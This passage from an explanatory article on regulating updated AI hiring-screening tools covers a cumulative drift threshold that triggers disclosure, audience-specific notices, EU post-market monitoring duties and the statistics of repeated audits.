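where $t_0$ is the time of approval, $t_i$ is the time of the update, Δ is the distance between the two sets of measurements and θ is the agreed threshold. One simple distance is the sum of the absolute differences. If the screening company tracks three measurements and sets the threshold at 1, three updates might look like this:

| Version | Average gap | Largest gap in any occupation | Share scoring above 70 | Distance from approval |
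|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 30.0% | 0 |
| First update | 0.2 | 0.9 | 30.2% | 0.3 |
| Second update | 0.2 | 1.0 | 30.5% | 0.7 |
| Third update | 0.3 | 1.1 | 30.8% | 1.2 |

The third update triggers a disclosure, although every measurement is still within its limit. Comparing each version only with the previous one would give distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the company would never have to disclose anything.

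Ferrario and Hatherley want the disclosure to suit its readers. In their example, a program that helps hospital staff decide where to treat stroke patients is updated. Staff would see a short notice that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, while auditors would get the full record. Similarly, a recruiter could see which kinds of applicant now score differently, and the authority could receive the test results.

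The rule can detect only what the provider measures. In the stroke example, overall accuracy improves slightly while recommendations for some elderly patients change, so a provider that tracked only overall accuracy would miss the problem. The screening company should therefore measure the gap for apprenticeships too as soon as it sells the tool for them again. Ferrario and Hatherley also leave the threshold and the weighting of the measurements to be settled case by case, and they have not tested their proposal on a real system.

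Disclosure to users does not replace monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools. Real applications don't come in matched pairs, so the screening company should also send new test pairs through the live system every month.

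Repeated testing makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good model, and the tests are independent, the model has a 71% chance of failing at least once in two years. Lowering the chance to about 0.2% per test keeps the total near 5%, but each test then needs more CVs to detect a real fault equally well. The CVs must also be new each time, because reusing data across audits invalidates the usual statistical guarantees, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns.
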